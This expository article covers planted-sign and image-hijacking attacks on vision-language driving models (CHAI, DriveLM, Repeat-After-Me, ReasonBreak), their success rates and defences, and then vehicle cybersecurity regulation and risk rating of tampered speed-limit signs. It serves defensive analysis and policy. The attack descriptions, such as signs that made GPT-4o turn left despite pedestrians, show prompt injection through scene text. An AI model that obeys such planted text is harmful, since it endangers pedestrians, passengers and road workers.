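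An English-speaking passer-by might notice an English sign and report it, so the team also tried signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English. GPT-4o output "turn left" for all three. These single examples show that signs in other languages can work, but the paper doesn't report how often they do. In another single example, a planted sign made GPT-4o choose a left turn even though a real stop sign was in view.

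### From a still picture to a moving car

None of these tests shows that a production car would obey such a sign. GPT-4o and InternVL are general-purpose models, and Burbano and colleagues did not test models trained specifically for driving. The driving scenes were still images, and DriveLM had no separate system that could reject a dangerous command. The whole study, including its drone tests, used only just over 100 images.

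A moving car also makes the same decision repeatedly. Suppose it acts on an unusual command only if three successive answers agree. If the attack succeeds on 82% of pictures and the answers are independent, it would succeed on $0.82^3 \approx 55\%$ of approaches. As with stickers, the answers probably aren't independent, so the true figure would lie between 55% and 82%. The only test in which a vehicle acted on the model's answers was a simulated drone landing, where a sign diverted the drone to the wrong roof in 92% of runs.

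In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection to CHAI, which asks the model what to do but gives it no user instruction that conflicts with the sign. They tested such conflicts, mainly in image editing and handling household objects. Simple misleading text in the picture changed GPT-4o's image-editing plans in about 8% of cases, and their most effective wording did so in 29%. The tasks differ too much from CHAI's to compare the results directly, but a clear instruction from the user may make a model harder to hijack.

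Newer models are still vulnerable. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), which did not involve driving, used specially designed images to hijack GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in 47% of cases each and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85%.

Evidence on driving models is more limited. Nvidia's Alpamayo model takes camera images, the car's recent path and a text prompt, and produces a path for the car to follow. According to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026), the prompt includes the sentence "You are a driving assistant that generates safe and accurate actions."

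*ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked version 1.5 through its text inputs instead of signs. In three tests that altered navigation commands, the attacks changed the model's reasoning as intended in 44% to 63% of cases, but among those successful attacks the collision rate rose by at most 1.4 percentage points. A model's written reasoning can evidently change a lot while its path stays about as safe as before, so CHAI's success rates, which are based on written commands, could overstate the effect on a model like this one.

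### Language models on the road in 2026

Waymo's robotaxi software uses a vision-language model to interpret unusual scenes, but not to steer. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two parts that work side by side. One combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. The other is a "Driving VLM", which was trained with the help of Google's Gemini and interprets camera images. If a vehicle ahead is on fire but the lane beside it is clear, the language model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route. A third part uses both outputs to plan the car's path. A diagram in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows that the language model takes text prompts and produces descriptions and reasons.

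Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the language model's contributions "hints" and says such models are too slow for real-time control. A separate onboard system checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can reject it. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, warns in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models still hallucinate, meaning they produce false statements.

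This design should stop the left turn in the DriveLM example, because lidar would detect the pedestrians regardless of the sign. It would be less useful against a planted sign that sends the car on a pointless detour, since the detour may be legal and free of obstacles. Waymo has not published a test of the check against planted signs. Waymo had already described the check when one of its cars passed the school bus in Austin in January 2026, so it doesn't catch every violation.

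The Chinese carmaker XPeng gives its model a more direct role in driving. Its second-generation system is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which outputs driving actions. MotorBox's *Ho provato Xpeng P7 con VLA 2.0 in Cina* reports that the system turns camera images into driving decisions in a single process, without detailed maps or lidar. XPeng sells it as Level 2 assistance, so the driver can overrule it.

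Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026) dates the full rollout to 22 September 2026. In November, XPeng introduced a way to run the system on Orin-X chips as well, according to Sia's *XPENG Introduces TuringPAI, Bringing Second-Generation VLA Models to Orin-X Chips* (2026). XPeng plans to offer the system worldwide from 2027 if regulators approve. A company text in She Says' *XPENG pokazał przyszłość Physical AI* claims that the system coped with varied road signs in Munich.

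XPeng's system has the word "language" in its name, but it is unclear whether it would follow written orders, since a model that goes straight from images to actions may make little use of written words. It is also unclear whether XPeng has a separate check that can reject a path, as Waymo does, or relies on the driver to do this.

### Which signs should a car obey?

A road worker may hold up a handwritten board, and a car that ignores all text except official signs could drive into the work zone. Burbano and colleagues therefore reject ignoring unofficial text as a defence. They also reject requiring proof of who wrote an instruction, since a public street has no fixed group of trusted people. They suggest filters for suspicious text, training models to resist planted commands, and methods with mathematical guarantees, but they tested none of these.

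*Repeat-After-Me* tested three simple defences: compressing the image, lowering its resolution, and extracting the text and giving it to the model separately. None brought the attack's success rate close to zero on all three models. The attackers had not adapted their images to the defences, so the results probably overstate how well the defences work.

Chang and colleagues divided the work among three agents. One lists any instructions in the picture, another judges whether to follow them or the user, and the last makes the plan. They measured how often text in the picture, either misleading or helpful, pulled the plan away from the user's instruction:

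| Model | Misleading text, no defence | Misleading text, with defence | Helpful text, no defence | Helpful text, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 0.7% | 65.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 0.7% | 45.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 3.3% | 9.3% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 38.0% |

Tests need to include both misleading text and helpful warnings. Without the defence, GPT-5 followed no misleading text but also ignored nearly all the helpful warnings, so a test with only misleading text would have made it look secure. The judging step is essential to the defence. When the team left it out and only listed the instructions for the model, Gemini followed misleading text in 36% of cases instead of 5.5%.

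The defence may work less well on a road. In the household tests, the wording often revealed the attack, as with an order to throw a credit card into the bin. In Chang and colleagues' driving illustration, a car that obeys the words "turn right" goes round a roadblock in one picture and off a cliff in another. The judging agent would have to understand the surroundings as well as the text before the car reached the sign. Three agents also take longer than one, and Waymo already considers a single vision-language model too slow for real-time control.

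The survey's idea of authority suggests a simpler rule that limits what text in the scene is allowed to change. A carmaker could let a written sign make the car slow down or stop, but never let it cancel braking for a pedestrian. The planted sign in DriveLM would then have had no effect. Someone could still strand a robotaxi with a false "road closed" sign, and a car that ignored such signs to avoid this would drive into real roadworks.

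## What carmakers must prove about the security of perception

A map check, a second kind of sensor or a limit on what a sign can make a car do would each stop some of the attacks described so far. Whether carmakers must use any of these defenses depends largely on *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the main international law on vehicle cybersecurity. It comes from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules also apply in many countries outside Europe. The regulation requires carmakers to identify threats to their cars and protect against them, but it does not mention road signs, cameras or machine learning.

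### Approving the company, then the car

A carmaker needs two approvals. For the first, an authority examines the company's cybersecurity management system, its procedures for finding risks, testing cars, supervising suppliers and responding to attacks. These procedures must cover a vehicle type from its development until the last car of that type is off the road. The authority then issues a certificate that lasts up to three years.

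The second approval is for the vehicle type. The carmaker submits its risk assessment, the protective measures it chose and the results of its own tests. The authority checks these documents and tests some of the measures on a vehicle. It must refuse approval if the carmaker ignored a threat listed in the regulation's annex, left a known risk without protection or tested too little. After approval, the carmaker must report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its measures still work.

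Much of this process depends on the carmaker's own judgement. The vehicle tests check measures that the carmaker has documented, and they focus on risks that its own assessment rates as high. A carmaker that rates altered signs as a low risk may therefore never have to show the authority how its car reads them. Buyers can't easily check this, because authorities share the approval documents through a secure database.

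According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023), 58 parties to a 1958 UN agreement on vehicle approval were applying the regulation in June 2023. The EU made it compulsory for new models from July 2022 and for all new vehicles from July 2024, in the same law and on the same dates as intelligent speed assistance. The United States and China have not joined the 1958 agreement, so the regulation does not bind carmakers there unless they export.

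### Does a sticker count as a cyber threat?

The annex lists about 70 examples of threats and attack methods, most of which involve servers, messages, software or stolen data. Four come close to the attacks on perception:

| Entry | Wording | Prescribed measure | Use against attacks on perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | "Spoofing of messages by impersonation" | Verify that messages are authentic and intact | None for a painted sign, which has no digital signature |
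| 6.1 | "Accepting information from an unreliable or untrusted source" | The same | The same |
| 16.3 | "Interference with short range wireless systems or sensors" | Security controls on systems with remote access | Little against ultrasonic noise, which needs no access |
| 32.1 | "Manipulation of the information collected by a sensor" | Prevent and detect unauthorised access | Some against tape on a lens, none against tape on a sign |

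The most useful measure for perception is comparing data from different sources, which UNECE suggests elsewhere in the annex as a defence against falsified records, such as a car's mileage. A car does this when it checks a sign against a map, or a camera image against an ultrasonic echo.

The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", so a carmaker could argue that it doesn't cover altered signs, because a sticker on a sign touches no component of the car. But entry 32.1 gives the example of a magnet used to tamper with a sensor on the gearbox. The sensor measures the magnetic field correctly, but the field no longer comes from the gearbox alone. An altered sign affects a camera in much the same way, except that the attacker doesn't have to touch the car.

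The regulation also requires carmakers to consider "any other relevant risk" and to find another measure if the listed one does not work. After a decade of published attacks, a carmaker could hardly argue that altered signs are irrelevant to a car that changes its speed because of them. The better reading is that the maker of such a car must assess the risk but may decide how serious it is and what to do about it.

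### Rating an altered speed-limit sign

The Vehicle Certification Agency, a British approval authority, notes in its guide *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the requirements of Regulation 155 map closely to ISO/SAE 21434. This voluntary standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles includes a method for rating threats. Gahm and colleagues used a similar assessment to rate attacks on ultrasonic sensors.

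Suppose a carmaker assesses the risk that somebody alters a temporary 30 km/h sign at roadworks so that the car reads 80. The asset is the speed limit stored in the car, and the property to protect is its integrity, meaning that the stored limit matches the real one. The damage is a collision with a road worker at too high a speed. On the attack path, the attacker alters the sign, the camera records it, the network misreads it, and the software accepts the reading because no map lists the sign.

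To rate feasibility, the standard offers a method that adds up points for the effort an attacker needs. On its example scale, up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The carmaker in this example compares two ways of altering the sign:

| What the attacker needs | Changing the shape of a digit | Designing a pattern on another network |
|---|---|---|
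| Time | Up to a week: 1 | Up to six months: 17 |
| Skill | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the car | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Access to the sign | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment, including a car for testing | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 9 | 28 |
| Feasibility | High | Very low |

The choices in this table are illustrative, and the time needed is especially uncertain. Points for effort do not directly account for the chance that a pattern may fail, but failed attempts can be counted as time. Only 2 of the 30 combinations that Wang and colleagues tried on production cars worked. If an attacker had the same success rate and needed a week for each attempt, finding one that worked would take about 15 weeks on average, which is within the six-month band. If the attacker succeeded within a month, the time score would be 4 instead of 17, which would lower the total to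 15 and raise the feasibility to medium.

The easiest attack path determines the feasibility rating, so the rating is high. The carmaker could lower it by showing that its camera reads altered digits correctly, as Mobileye said its newer cameras did. Without such a test, the carmaker has no good reason to dismiss the easier attack.

The impact depends on what the car does with the limit. If the car only displays "80", the driver still has to believe the number and accelerate. The carmaker might rate this impact as moderate, meaning light or moderate injuries. If the cruise control adopts the limit by itself, the car may accelerate past the workers before the driver reacts, so a severe rating, meaning life-threatening or fatal injuries, is more appropriate.

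ISO/SAE 21434 uses risk values from 1 to 5 but lets companies choose how to calculate them. Suppose the carmaker uses

$$R = 1 + I \times F$$

where the impact $I$ is 0 for negligible, 1 for moderate, 1.5 for major and 2 for severe, and the feasibility $F$ is 0 for very low, 1 for low, 1.5 for medium and 2 for high.

| | Car that displays the limit | Car that obeys the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | Moderate: 1 | Severe: 2 |
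| Feasibility | High: 2 | High: 2 |
| Risk | 3 | 5 |
| Treatment | Accept the risk and tell drivers that the real sign applies | Ask the driver to confirm any increase in speed |
| Risk after treatment | 3 | 3 |

The attack is equally easy in both cases, so the rating changes only at the impact step. Requiring confirmation lowers the second car's risk to 3 because its driver again has to accept the false limit before the car accelerates. For a permanent sign, the carmaker could also require a higher limit to match the map before the car adopts it. If this reduced the attack's feasibility to low, the risk would fall to 1 + 1 × 1 = 2. The map can't help with temporary limits at roadworks.

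The moderate rating, and so the gap between the two cars, is justified only if most drivers would notice the real sign. A driver who trusts the display could also kill a worker, so a carmaker that rated only the worst possible injury would give both cars a 5. A carmaker should support the assumption about drivers with tests, especially as it determines whether the authority is likely to examine the function at all.

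The carmaker needs to assess separately the risk from a sign that makes the speed limit appear too low, because asking the driver to confirm speed increases does not stop a car from slowing abruptly on a motorway. Gentler deceleration would help, as would a map that shows the road's normal limit.

### Between the safety team and the security team

A carmaker also has to deal with signs that nobody has tampered with. ISO 21448, another voluntary standard, covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design can't handle a situation, or when people misuse a function in a foreseeable way. Engineers look for "triggering conditions" such as low sun, snow or a faded digit. They improve the function or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard does not cover deliberate attacks, which fall under cybersecurity.

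ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies this kind of safety work to AI. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a provisional standard.) Engineers following it have to set safety requirements for the AI component, choose and check training data to suit those requirements, and gather evidence that the component meets them. They also have to keep monitoring the component after the car is on sale. For a sign reader, this could reveal that the training pictures contain too few worn signs or that the network performs badly in one country.

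A carmaker's safety and security teams can both fail to guard against a piece of tape that changes a digit on a sign. The safety team might estimate that dirt produces the same shape on one sign in a million and accept the risk. The security team might concentrate on intruders who reach the car's software and leave the sign to the safety team. Both approaches are reasonable, but an attacker can tape a sign on a busy road and expose every passing car to the rare case.

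The carmaker can close this gap by having both teams work from one list of altered and unusual inputs, with a named person responsible for each. The safety team's pictures of damaged signs would be useful for security tests, and successful attacks would show the safety team which details the network relies on. UNECE hints at such cooperation in Regulation 155, where a footnote on the expertise that approval authorities need gives ISO/SAE 21434 and an earlier version of ISO 21448 as examples of relevant standards.

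### Rules for parking, assistance and driverless cars

Other UN regulations cover how the car acts on what it perceives. Regulation 79, on steering, covers parking assistance at up to 10 km/h. When drivers park from outside the car, they must stay within 6 metres and keep operating the remote control, and the car must stop when they let go. Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems and requires them to check that the driver remains engaged. Neither regulation specifies a test with deliberately altered signs or false echoes.

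Regulation 185, a new regulation for automated driving systems, covers cars that do the whole driving task themselves. UNECE's vehicle forum approved it on 24 June 2026, along with a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, for countries outside the 1958 agreement. According to the United Nations (2026), Regulation 185 will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to that agreement object within six months of 30 July, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

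The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explain that the new rules rely less on fixed tests than on the carmaker's safety management, its safety case and monitoring of cars in use. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, says the rules remain consistent with Regulation 155 on cybersecurity. A carmaker could include attacks on perception in its safety case, but a general duty to be safe does not specifically require a test with an altered sign.

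Regulators are still working out how to assess the learned parts of these systems. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UN vehicle documents, lists a British paper from September 2026 that identified requirements in Regulation 185 with no matching provision for assessing them. In October, Japan proposed examining whether systems that use one AI model for the whole driving task need their own requirements. Japan's concerns include that it is hard to see how such a model reaches a decision and to find the cause after an accident.

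The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets rules for fully automated vehicles, including automated valet parking. The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further by explicitly listing adversarial examples among the attacks that high-risk AI systems must resist where appropriate. The Act does not impose this duty directly on vehicles covered by EU type approval, because it exempts them from most of its requirements. But the Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components, so a future vehicle regulation could require cars to resist adversarial examples.

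### The United States and China

American carmakers certify their own cars instead of applying for approval, and no federal standard requires them to prove that perception is secure. NHTSA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022) is more specific about perception than Regulation 155. Its item G.6, quoted in Upstream's *NHTSA Updates US Cybersecurity Guidelines for Vehicles*, recommends that manufacturers consider "road sign modification", camera blinding and inputs that cause false detections by machine learning. But this guidance is not binding, as the law firm Hunton confirms in *NHTSA Publishes Final Cybersecurity Best Practices*.

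This could change for driverless cars. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency began work in March on performance requirements for automated driving. The United States also voted for Global Technical Regulation 26, and that vote commits it to start a national process. However, NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country can decline to adopt the rules if it gives its reasons in writing. The agency is updating its voluntary guidance too, but none of the 15 or so possible chapters that GlobalAutoRegs lists is specifically about cybersecurity.

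China has a compulsory cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024, which has applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026. Like Regulation 155, it requires a management system, but it also sets out technical requirements and test methods, mainly for outside connections, communications, software updates and data. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative at a UN meeting in January 2026 described a national regulation on automated driving based on the draft UN text, with additional and more detailed provisions.

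None of the rules described here prescribes a test of perception against adversarial examples. Regulation 155 comes closest because it requires "appropriate and sufficient testing" of the carmaker's security measures. If a carmaker lists a map check as its defence against altered signs, an authority can test the check with an altered sign. If the carmaker lists no defence, the authority can question the risk assessment, but the regulation does not specify a standard altered sign to use in a test.

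### Should an adversarial test be compulsory?

The best argument for a compulsory test comes from the study of four production cars. Only one of them was vulnerable to the altered stop signs, and no one could have learned this from their published specifications. The driving also took little time, since 90 approaches of 50 metres at 8 km/h add up to just over half an hour, although designing the patterns and setting up the signs take much longer.

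A test would also make carmakers support their risk ratings with evidence. At present, a carmaker can rate an attack as very difficult because it assumes that attackers can't inspect the network. But some attacks, such as the tape on the speed-limit sign, don't require that access.

However, a small test can easily miss a weakness. The vulnerable car had two functions, each tested with six patterns, and failed in 2 of these 12 combinations. If an inspector had picked three of the 12 at random, the chance of missing both failures would have been

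$$\frac{10}{12} \times \frac{9}{11} \times \frac{8}{10} \approx 55\%$$

so the car would have passed more often than not. If the inspector always used the same published patterns, carmakers could train their networks on them and pass without becoming much safer against new ones. Keeping the patterns secret and changing them regularly would help, much as the EU bars carmakers from practising on the route of the speed-assistance test.

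Secret test patterns create a legal difficulty in the United States because, as NHTSA notes, a federal safety standard must set objective requirements, and a manufacturer must be able to make sure that its vehicle meets them. Lighting also affects test results. DiffSign's false stop sign worked far less often at night than in sunshine, so two inspectors could get different results from the same poster. Fixed lighting on an indoor track would make the test repeatable but less like a road.

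Another objection is that carmakers update networks faster than authorities can approve them. Tesla sent out six updates to Summon within a year, and repeating a full test after each one would delay fixes. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed instead to regulate how companies manage AI, including their data, testing and control of changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this would remove the need for AI tests of individual products and new approvals for updated models. But the proposal has the same weakness as Regulation 155, since an authority could approve a good procedure without learning whether the car misreads a sign.

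The cars in Thatcham's road test often displayed the wrong speed limit after a change, even though nobody had tampered with the signs. For a car that only displays the limit, reducing those errors would probably help drivers far more than an adversarial test would.

The case for a test is much stronger when a car acts on a sign without asking the driver. An authority could then require a test with a modest set of unpublished patterns, repeated when the carmaker replaces the network but not after every small update. The test should judge the car's final behaviour and include ordinary signs. Without ordinary signs, a system could pass even if it missed nearly all genuine signs, as the detector with the NutNet defence did.
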